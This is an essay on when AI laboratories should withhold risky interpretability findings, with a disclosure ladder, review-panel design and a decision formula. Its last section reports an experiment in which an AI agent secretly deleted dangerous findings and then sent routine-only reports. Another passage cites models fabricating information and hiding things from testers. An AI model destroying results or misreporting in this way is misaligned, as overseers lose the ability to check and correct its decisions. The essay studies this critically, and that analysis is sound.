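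Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the locks. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the phone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is hard to change. Software that detects fakes helps only partly, because attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security.

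Their analysis covers deliberate misuse, but they suggest extending it to people who use a technology carelessly. For interpretability, the "attackers" would be developers who build stronger models without enough safety work, and the "defenders" would be developers who use the finding to repair their models. In the case of the idle attention heads, these could be the same companies, because a competitor that reads the explanation can fix the forgetting and build a cheaper model in the same month.

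Publication most benefits people who can use the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call being in a "Goldilocks zone". A hobbyist can't train a large model with the redesign, and the leading laboratory may already have it, so companies just behind the leader would probably gain most. This should worry reviewers who fear that many developers will have dangerous models, but those who mainly fear the arrival of the first extremely capable model have less reason to worry, unless the leader speeds up to protect its position.

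### What the laboratories do now

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The lab holds "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth releasing, according to the article as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

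The newspaper's sources, seven current and former DeepMind scientists, said the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind also reportedly held back work that showed its own models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). A safety review would usually release such papers, because users need to know where a model fails. A safety embargo could also reasonably last six months, but DeepMind seems to have chosen which papers to hold back on commercial grounds.

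Other AI companies have little commercial reason to publish either. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study by the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis of all 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion at some time up to 2025. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The study understates what companies release because it did not count blog posts and technical reports, which many of them prefer.

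Anthropic has described its review process only in outline. In 2023, someone asked the company how it decides what to publish, citing Hyena as an example of capability research that had drawn on its interpretability papers. An employee replied that Anthropic doesn't treat any research area as automatically safe to publish, weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal procedure for difficult cases. The employee thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe. That is a fair reason to keep some examples private, but Anthropic could still disclose who sits on the review or how often it blocks a paper.

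Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, is more explicit about risk reports, with sections on redacting them, choosing external reviewers and giving those reviewers access. But a paper on attention heads would not normally be part of a risk report.

OpenAI has been less clear about research papers. A participant in another forum discussion thought OpenAI did something similar to Anthropic but knew of no written policy. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases of its models fabricating information and hiding things from testers (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). The company will therefore sometimes publish bad news about its models, but these disclosures don't show how it would treat a finding that could help its competitors.

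### Navaie's disclosure ladder

Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure. The right-hand column applies them to the idle attention heads.

| Level | What researchers release | What the team could do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, methods of evaluation and overall results | Publish everything |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without sensitive prompts, trained weights or details of attacks | Publish the alarm and leave out the redesign |
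| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders under agreed terms | Send the full paper to chosen safety researchers |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, the material later | Announce a restriction and set a date |

The aim is to let outsiders check a safety claim without giving them everything they need to copy the work. Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. The comparison is a little too generous to AI companies, which have less reason to publish. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas quoted by 许, points out that patents can protect a drug company's published findings, while an AI company often gains little by disclosing an advance. Google patented parts of the transformer, but according to another researcher,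 nobody paid to use it.

Redaction also works worse for interpretability than for most safety research. A team that tests a model for dangerous behaviour can remove the prompts and still report how often the behaviour occurred. If the sensitive part of an interpretability finding is the explanation itself, removing it may leave too little for anyone to check.

Navaie's pilot study suggests that withholding findings might prevent less scrutiny than supporters of openness expect. None of ten alignment papers, two of them on mechanistic interpretability, cited an independent check of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%. The study also looked only at checks that the papers themselves cited, so it would have missed later outside tests like those done on sparse autoencoders, and withholding would have prevented those tests.

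### What should trigger a review

In 1981 the NSA named the research areas in which it wanted to see papers, and authors decided whether to send them. An AI laboratory can require its staff to submit their work, but it should fully review only three kinds: work that explains why an architecture is wasteful or fails, work that offers a general theory of how networks store information or learn, and work that shows a measured gain in efficiency. For the third kind, a laboratory might review any finding that saves more than 10% of the computing power needed for a given result, which would equal about five weeks of progress if algorithms improved threefold a year.

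Measuring the gain can create the hazard, because someone has to build the more efficient model first. The laboratory could instead ask an engineer who designs model architectures to read the draft for an hour and list what they would try next. If the list contains nothing new, the laboratory can publish the paper.

Review should begin before the draft circulates. By the time the NSA objected to Merkle's cipher paper, too many people had copies for it to be contained. Shevlane and Dafoe think reviewers should be ready to judge a strand of research as well as a single paper. This would help with findings like Google's multiplication method, which looked unrelated to elliptic curves but revealed most of the secret circuits.

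Reviewers would still miss some findings, so they should also read a random sample of papers that triggered no review. If 5% of those papers should have triggered one, a sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one such paper (1 − 0.95²⁰).

### Who reviews, and by what test

Navaie would have at least three people decide on each restriction: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not work on the study, and an outside expert. If the subject is proprietary, a company could use its own safety team instead of the outside expert, but it would still need a named outside reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. For claims that a company uses to justify releasing a model, Navaie wants a formal standing body that keeps minutes.

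For interpretability, the panel also needs somebody who designs model architectures. The NSA had excellent cryptographers and still did not see what Rivest's grant proposal might lead to. A specialist in attention heads could miss an engineering use that would be obvious to someone who trains models. The lead researcher should explain the work but probably should not vote, since authors usually want to publish. An executive responsible for selling the model probably should not vote either, since they may want to keep the finding secret.

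An outside expert should own no shares in the company or its competitors. The Cryptography Incident Review Group comes close to being a body that a laboratory could consult. A similar group for interpretability, with clear rules on conflicts of interest, could also help university researchers, who now have no obvious place to take a worrying result. Asking an AI company for advice would disclose the result to one of the developers they are worried about.

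Navaie's panel must record who could misuse the material and in what way, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level of disclosure applies, and when to reconsider. If any of these is missing, the panel should refuse the restriction. Anyone who wants secrecy therefore has to make the case for it, which is nearly the opposite of Inman's choice over the voice scrambler.

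A capability gain can be a concern even if nobody misuses it, so the panel needs questions other than the one about misuse. It should ask what a competent developer would build with the finding, how much that would save, and how long the developer would take to make the same finding without the paper. The panel should record any commercial reason for withholding separately, because a company may keep a trade secret but should not describe it as a safety measure.

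### Time limits, reasons and appeals

The review panel should have a deadline, and the authors should be free to publish if the panel misses it. Adleman's grant gave the government 60 days to decide whether his results needed classification. An AI laboratory should be able to decide faster, because its reviewers can talk to the authors. Any restriction should also expire on a fixed date unless the panel finds a new reason to extend it. Otherwise the laboratory can keep a harmless paper secret because nobody has time to look at it again.

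The panel should give authors the reasons for its decision. When the NSF agreed in 1977 to send research proposals to the NSA, it warned that it would not accept advice against funding a project if the agency gave no reasons. According to Wallerstein, the foundation kept the right to decide for itself. Most authors inside an AI company already know the sensitive part of their own finding, so the panel can usually explain its decision to them. This is harder when another team in the company is already using the finding in secret. A reviewer from outside both teams could then check the panel's explanation and tell the authors whether it is sound.

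Under Navaie's proposal, people can challenge a restriction because it is too broad, because the panel was not independent enough, or because the date for reconsidering it has passed. A new panel then decides, and at least half its members must have had no part in the first decision. The panel's members also sign a public record, so that critics know whom to question.

Appeals depend on people being free to speak. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 some DeepMind employees in London were unhappy with legally binding confidentiality terms that restricted what they could say publicly. A company's contracts should at least let any employee take a concern and the evidence for it to the appeal panel.

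### Credit, internal use and outside access

Breit meant to protect authors' credit by keeping the original dates on withheld fission papers. A modern team could publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the paper's text. When the paper came out, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the paper was finished by the date the hash was published. This would settle who was first, but it wouldn't help a young researcher who applies for a job during the delay. The laboratory would have to let a few trusted people read the paper and write references.

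Limits on how a company uses its withheld findings matter more than credit, and companies will like them less. If a panel withholds a redesign because it would bring stronger models sooner, the company should not use it to train its next model until the restriction ends. It could still use the explanation to repair existing models or build alarms. Moon reports that OpenAI doesn't think the industry has solved its safety problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A company with that view has a reason to accept such a limit.

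Some companies would reply that a careful developer should use the advantage to stay ahead of careless ones. That may be right, but a company making this argument should say openly that it is trying to win a race. A limit could also discourage engineers from submitting findings they want to use, so an outside auditor would need to compare a sample of new training methods with the list of restricted findings.

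Selected safety researchers should be able to read restricted papers and test their claims. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). A company can reasonably ask readers not to reveal a redesign, but it should let them say that it restricted something and whether a safety claim depends on the restricted part.

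### A public count

Each year a laboratory should publish how many findings it reviewed, how many it withheld, how many it later released, and how many its competitors found in the meantime. The last figure would provide the first real data on how long unpublished findings about neural networks stay private, although it would omit findings that competitors also kept secret.

Navaie goes further and wants a public entry for every restriction, with its level, the date for reconsidering it and the type of material withheld. This is sensible for findings that could be misused, since defenders may need a warning, but risky for findings that could improve capabilities. Competitors would learn where to look from an entry such as "attention architecture, withheld for six months". For such findings, the laboratory could show the full record to an outside auditor and publish only yearly totals. A small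 laboratory with one restricted finding might have to combine its figures with those of other laboratories.

### A decision rule and two examples

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* offers no general answer, so a panel has to decide case by case. A simple rule can at least make its members write down what they are assuming. Let h be the harm that a year of secrecy would avoid, s the safety value that other people lose in a year without the finding, and c the value of the outside scrutiny lost in a year. T is the planned delay in years, and τ is the expected private period within it, which depends on the rate of rediscovery r. The laboratory should withhold the finding for that long if

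h × τ > (s + c) × T

The harm avoided depends on τ because secrecy has less benefit once a competitor has the finding. The losses continue for the whole delay, because a competitor that discovers a cheaper architecture will probably keep it secret too, leaving safety researchers without it. If competitors always published immediately, the benefit and the losses would end at the same time, and the panel would only need to compare h with s + c.

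All the numbers below are invented. One unit is the value of a year's work by one good safety researcher, and the planned delay is one year. In this example, the laboratory doesn't use the finding to build stronger models during the delay.

| | Explanation of the idle attention heads | Theory of superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed saving in computing power | 20% | Tenfold |
| Harm avoided per year of secrecy (h) | 40 | 400 |
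| Average time to rediscovery | 3 months | 6 months |
| Expected private period (τ) | 0.25 years | 0.43 years |
| Harm avoided during the delay | 10 | 173 |
| Safety value lost (s) | 15 | 120 |
| Scrutiny lost (c) | 5 | 30 |
| Decision | Publish | Withhold, narrowly |

For the idle attention heads, whether to withhold the finding depends on how quickly competitors would rediscover it. If they needed a year on average instead of three months, the harm avoided would rise from 10 to 25, which is more than the 20 that other people lose. Withholding becomes the better choice when the average exceeds about seven and a half months.

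The theory of superposition is a closer case, because both its dangers and its uses are large. If its yearly safety value were 150 instead of 120, the losses would reach 180 and the laboratory should publish, but nobody could estimate that value precisely enough to tell 120 from 150.

The answer also changes if the company uses the theory to train its own models. Suppose this caused 40% of the harm that secrecy was supposed to prevent. Then h would fall to 240 and the harm avoided to 104, which is below the losses of 150, so the company could no longer justify a year's secrecy on safety grounds.

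Selective circulation improves the result much more. Suppose sharing the theory with chosen safety researchers recovered four-fifths of its safety value and half the scrutiny. The losses would fall from 150 to 39. With more people knowing the theory, a leak or rediscovery might come after four months on average, which would reduce the harm avoided to 127. The net benefit would still rise from 23 to 88. Circulation would help less with the finding about idle attention heads, because much of its safety value comes from other developers repairing their models, and those developers could also copy the redesign.

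The panel can also choose a shorter delay. Every extra week costs other people the same, but it is less likely to prevent anything because somebody may already have found the secret. Under these assumptions, the best length is

T = ln(h / (s + c)) / r

This gives a delay of about six months for the theory, without circulation, and its net benefit rises from 23 to 51. For the idle attention heads, it gives a delay of nine weeks, with a net benefit of only 1.5. The panel's own work and the researchers' frustration could easily cancel out that benefit, so the team might as well publish. If h is no greater than s + c, the panel should release the finding immediately and doesn't need to estimate r.

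Shevlane and Dafoe would leave some rediscoveries out of r. They think researchers should not justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, and should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Columbia's physicists, for example, released their fission papers in 1939 because Joliot was going to publish anyway. Laboratories that agreed on a common review could count only rediscoveries by people outside the agreement. If three-quarters of the people likely to find the idle attention heads worked at such laboratories, the average time to an outside rediscovery would rise from three months to a year, and the rule would favour withholding. But regulators might object if competing companies agreed to keep a cheaper technology off the market.

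The value of h will remain the most disputed number. It should be net of the good that cheaper AI would do, including economic benefits. Shevlane and Dafoe leave economic benefits out of their framework but want people to weigh them. 1a3orn and Soares would choose very different values of h for the same paper. If both wrote their values down, a panel could at least see whether the gap was large enough to change the decision.

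### When an AI agent makes the finding

All of this assumes that a person knows about the finding. In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested what happens when an AI agent discovers something dangerous and has to report to people.

The instructions told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had verified a discovery that no human could make in a lifetime. The only message it could send was a required progress report to an organisation, and such reports often leaked to the military. The main finding came with two or three others from the same field (mathematics, biology or physics). Each field had eight main findings, five of which had both good and harmful uses. In one mathematics test, the agent had a fast factoring method that would break RSA and had been verified on 4,096-bit numbers. The instructions never mentioned weapons or said that a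 finding was dangerous.

GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the trials, it deleted the result and didn't report it. In one trial, it erased the only copy of the factoring proof and then reported only routine results to the organisation. The other models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted a dangerous finding and always reported the deletion when they did.

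The scenario made secrecy unusually attractive. If no human can find something in a lifetime, r is close to zero and withholding it may prevent harm for decades. But real agents have competitors running similar models, which tend to find the same things. The agents in the experiment also had no private way to alert a responsible person, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 would have used one. The experiment covered three fields, and interpretability wasn't one of them.

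An agent that secretly deletes a finding makes the whole decision by itself, and nobody else can appeal because nobody else knows there was a decision. It could also do harm despite good intentions. If Claude Mythos Preview had deleted its attack on HAWK, the designers might have gone on recommending the scheme.

Laboratories can reduce the risk by saving agents' results where the agents can't delete them, and by giving agents a confidential way to report a finding they think is dangerous. An agent could then leave the finding out of an ordinary report, as long as it told the review panel. The behaviour of the other three models suggests that developers can get agents to be open about what they delete.

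Agents can also use a finding without publishing it. While improving a company's training code, an agent might discover why attention heads become idle, change the architecture, and go on to its next task. A review process that starts with manuscripts would miss this finding because no one wrote a paper. A laboratory that relies on agents for research would therefore also need to review important changes to its training code and ask the agents what they learned that led to each one.
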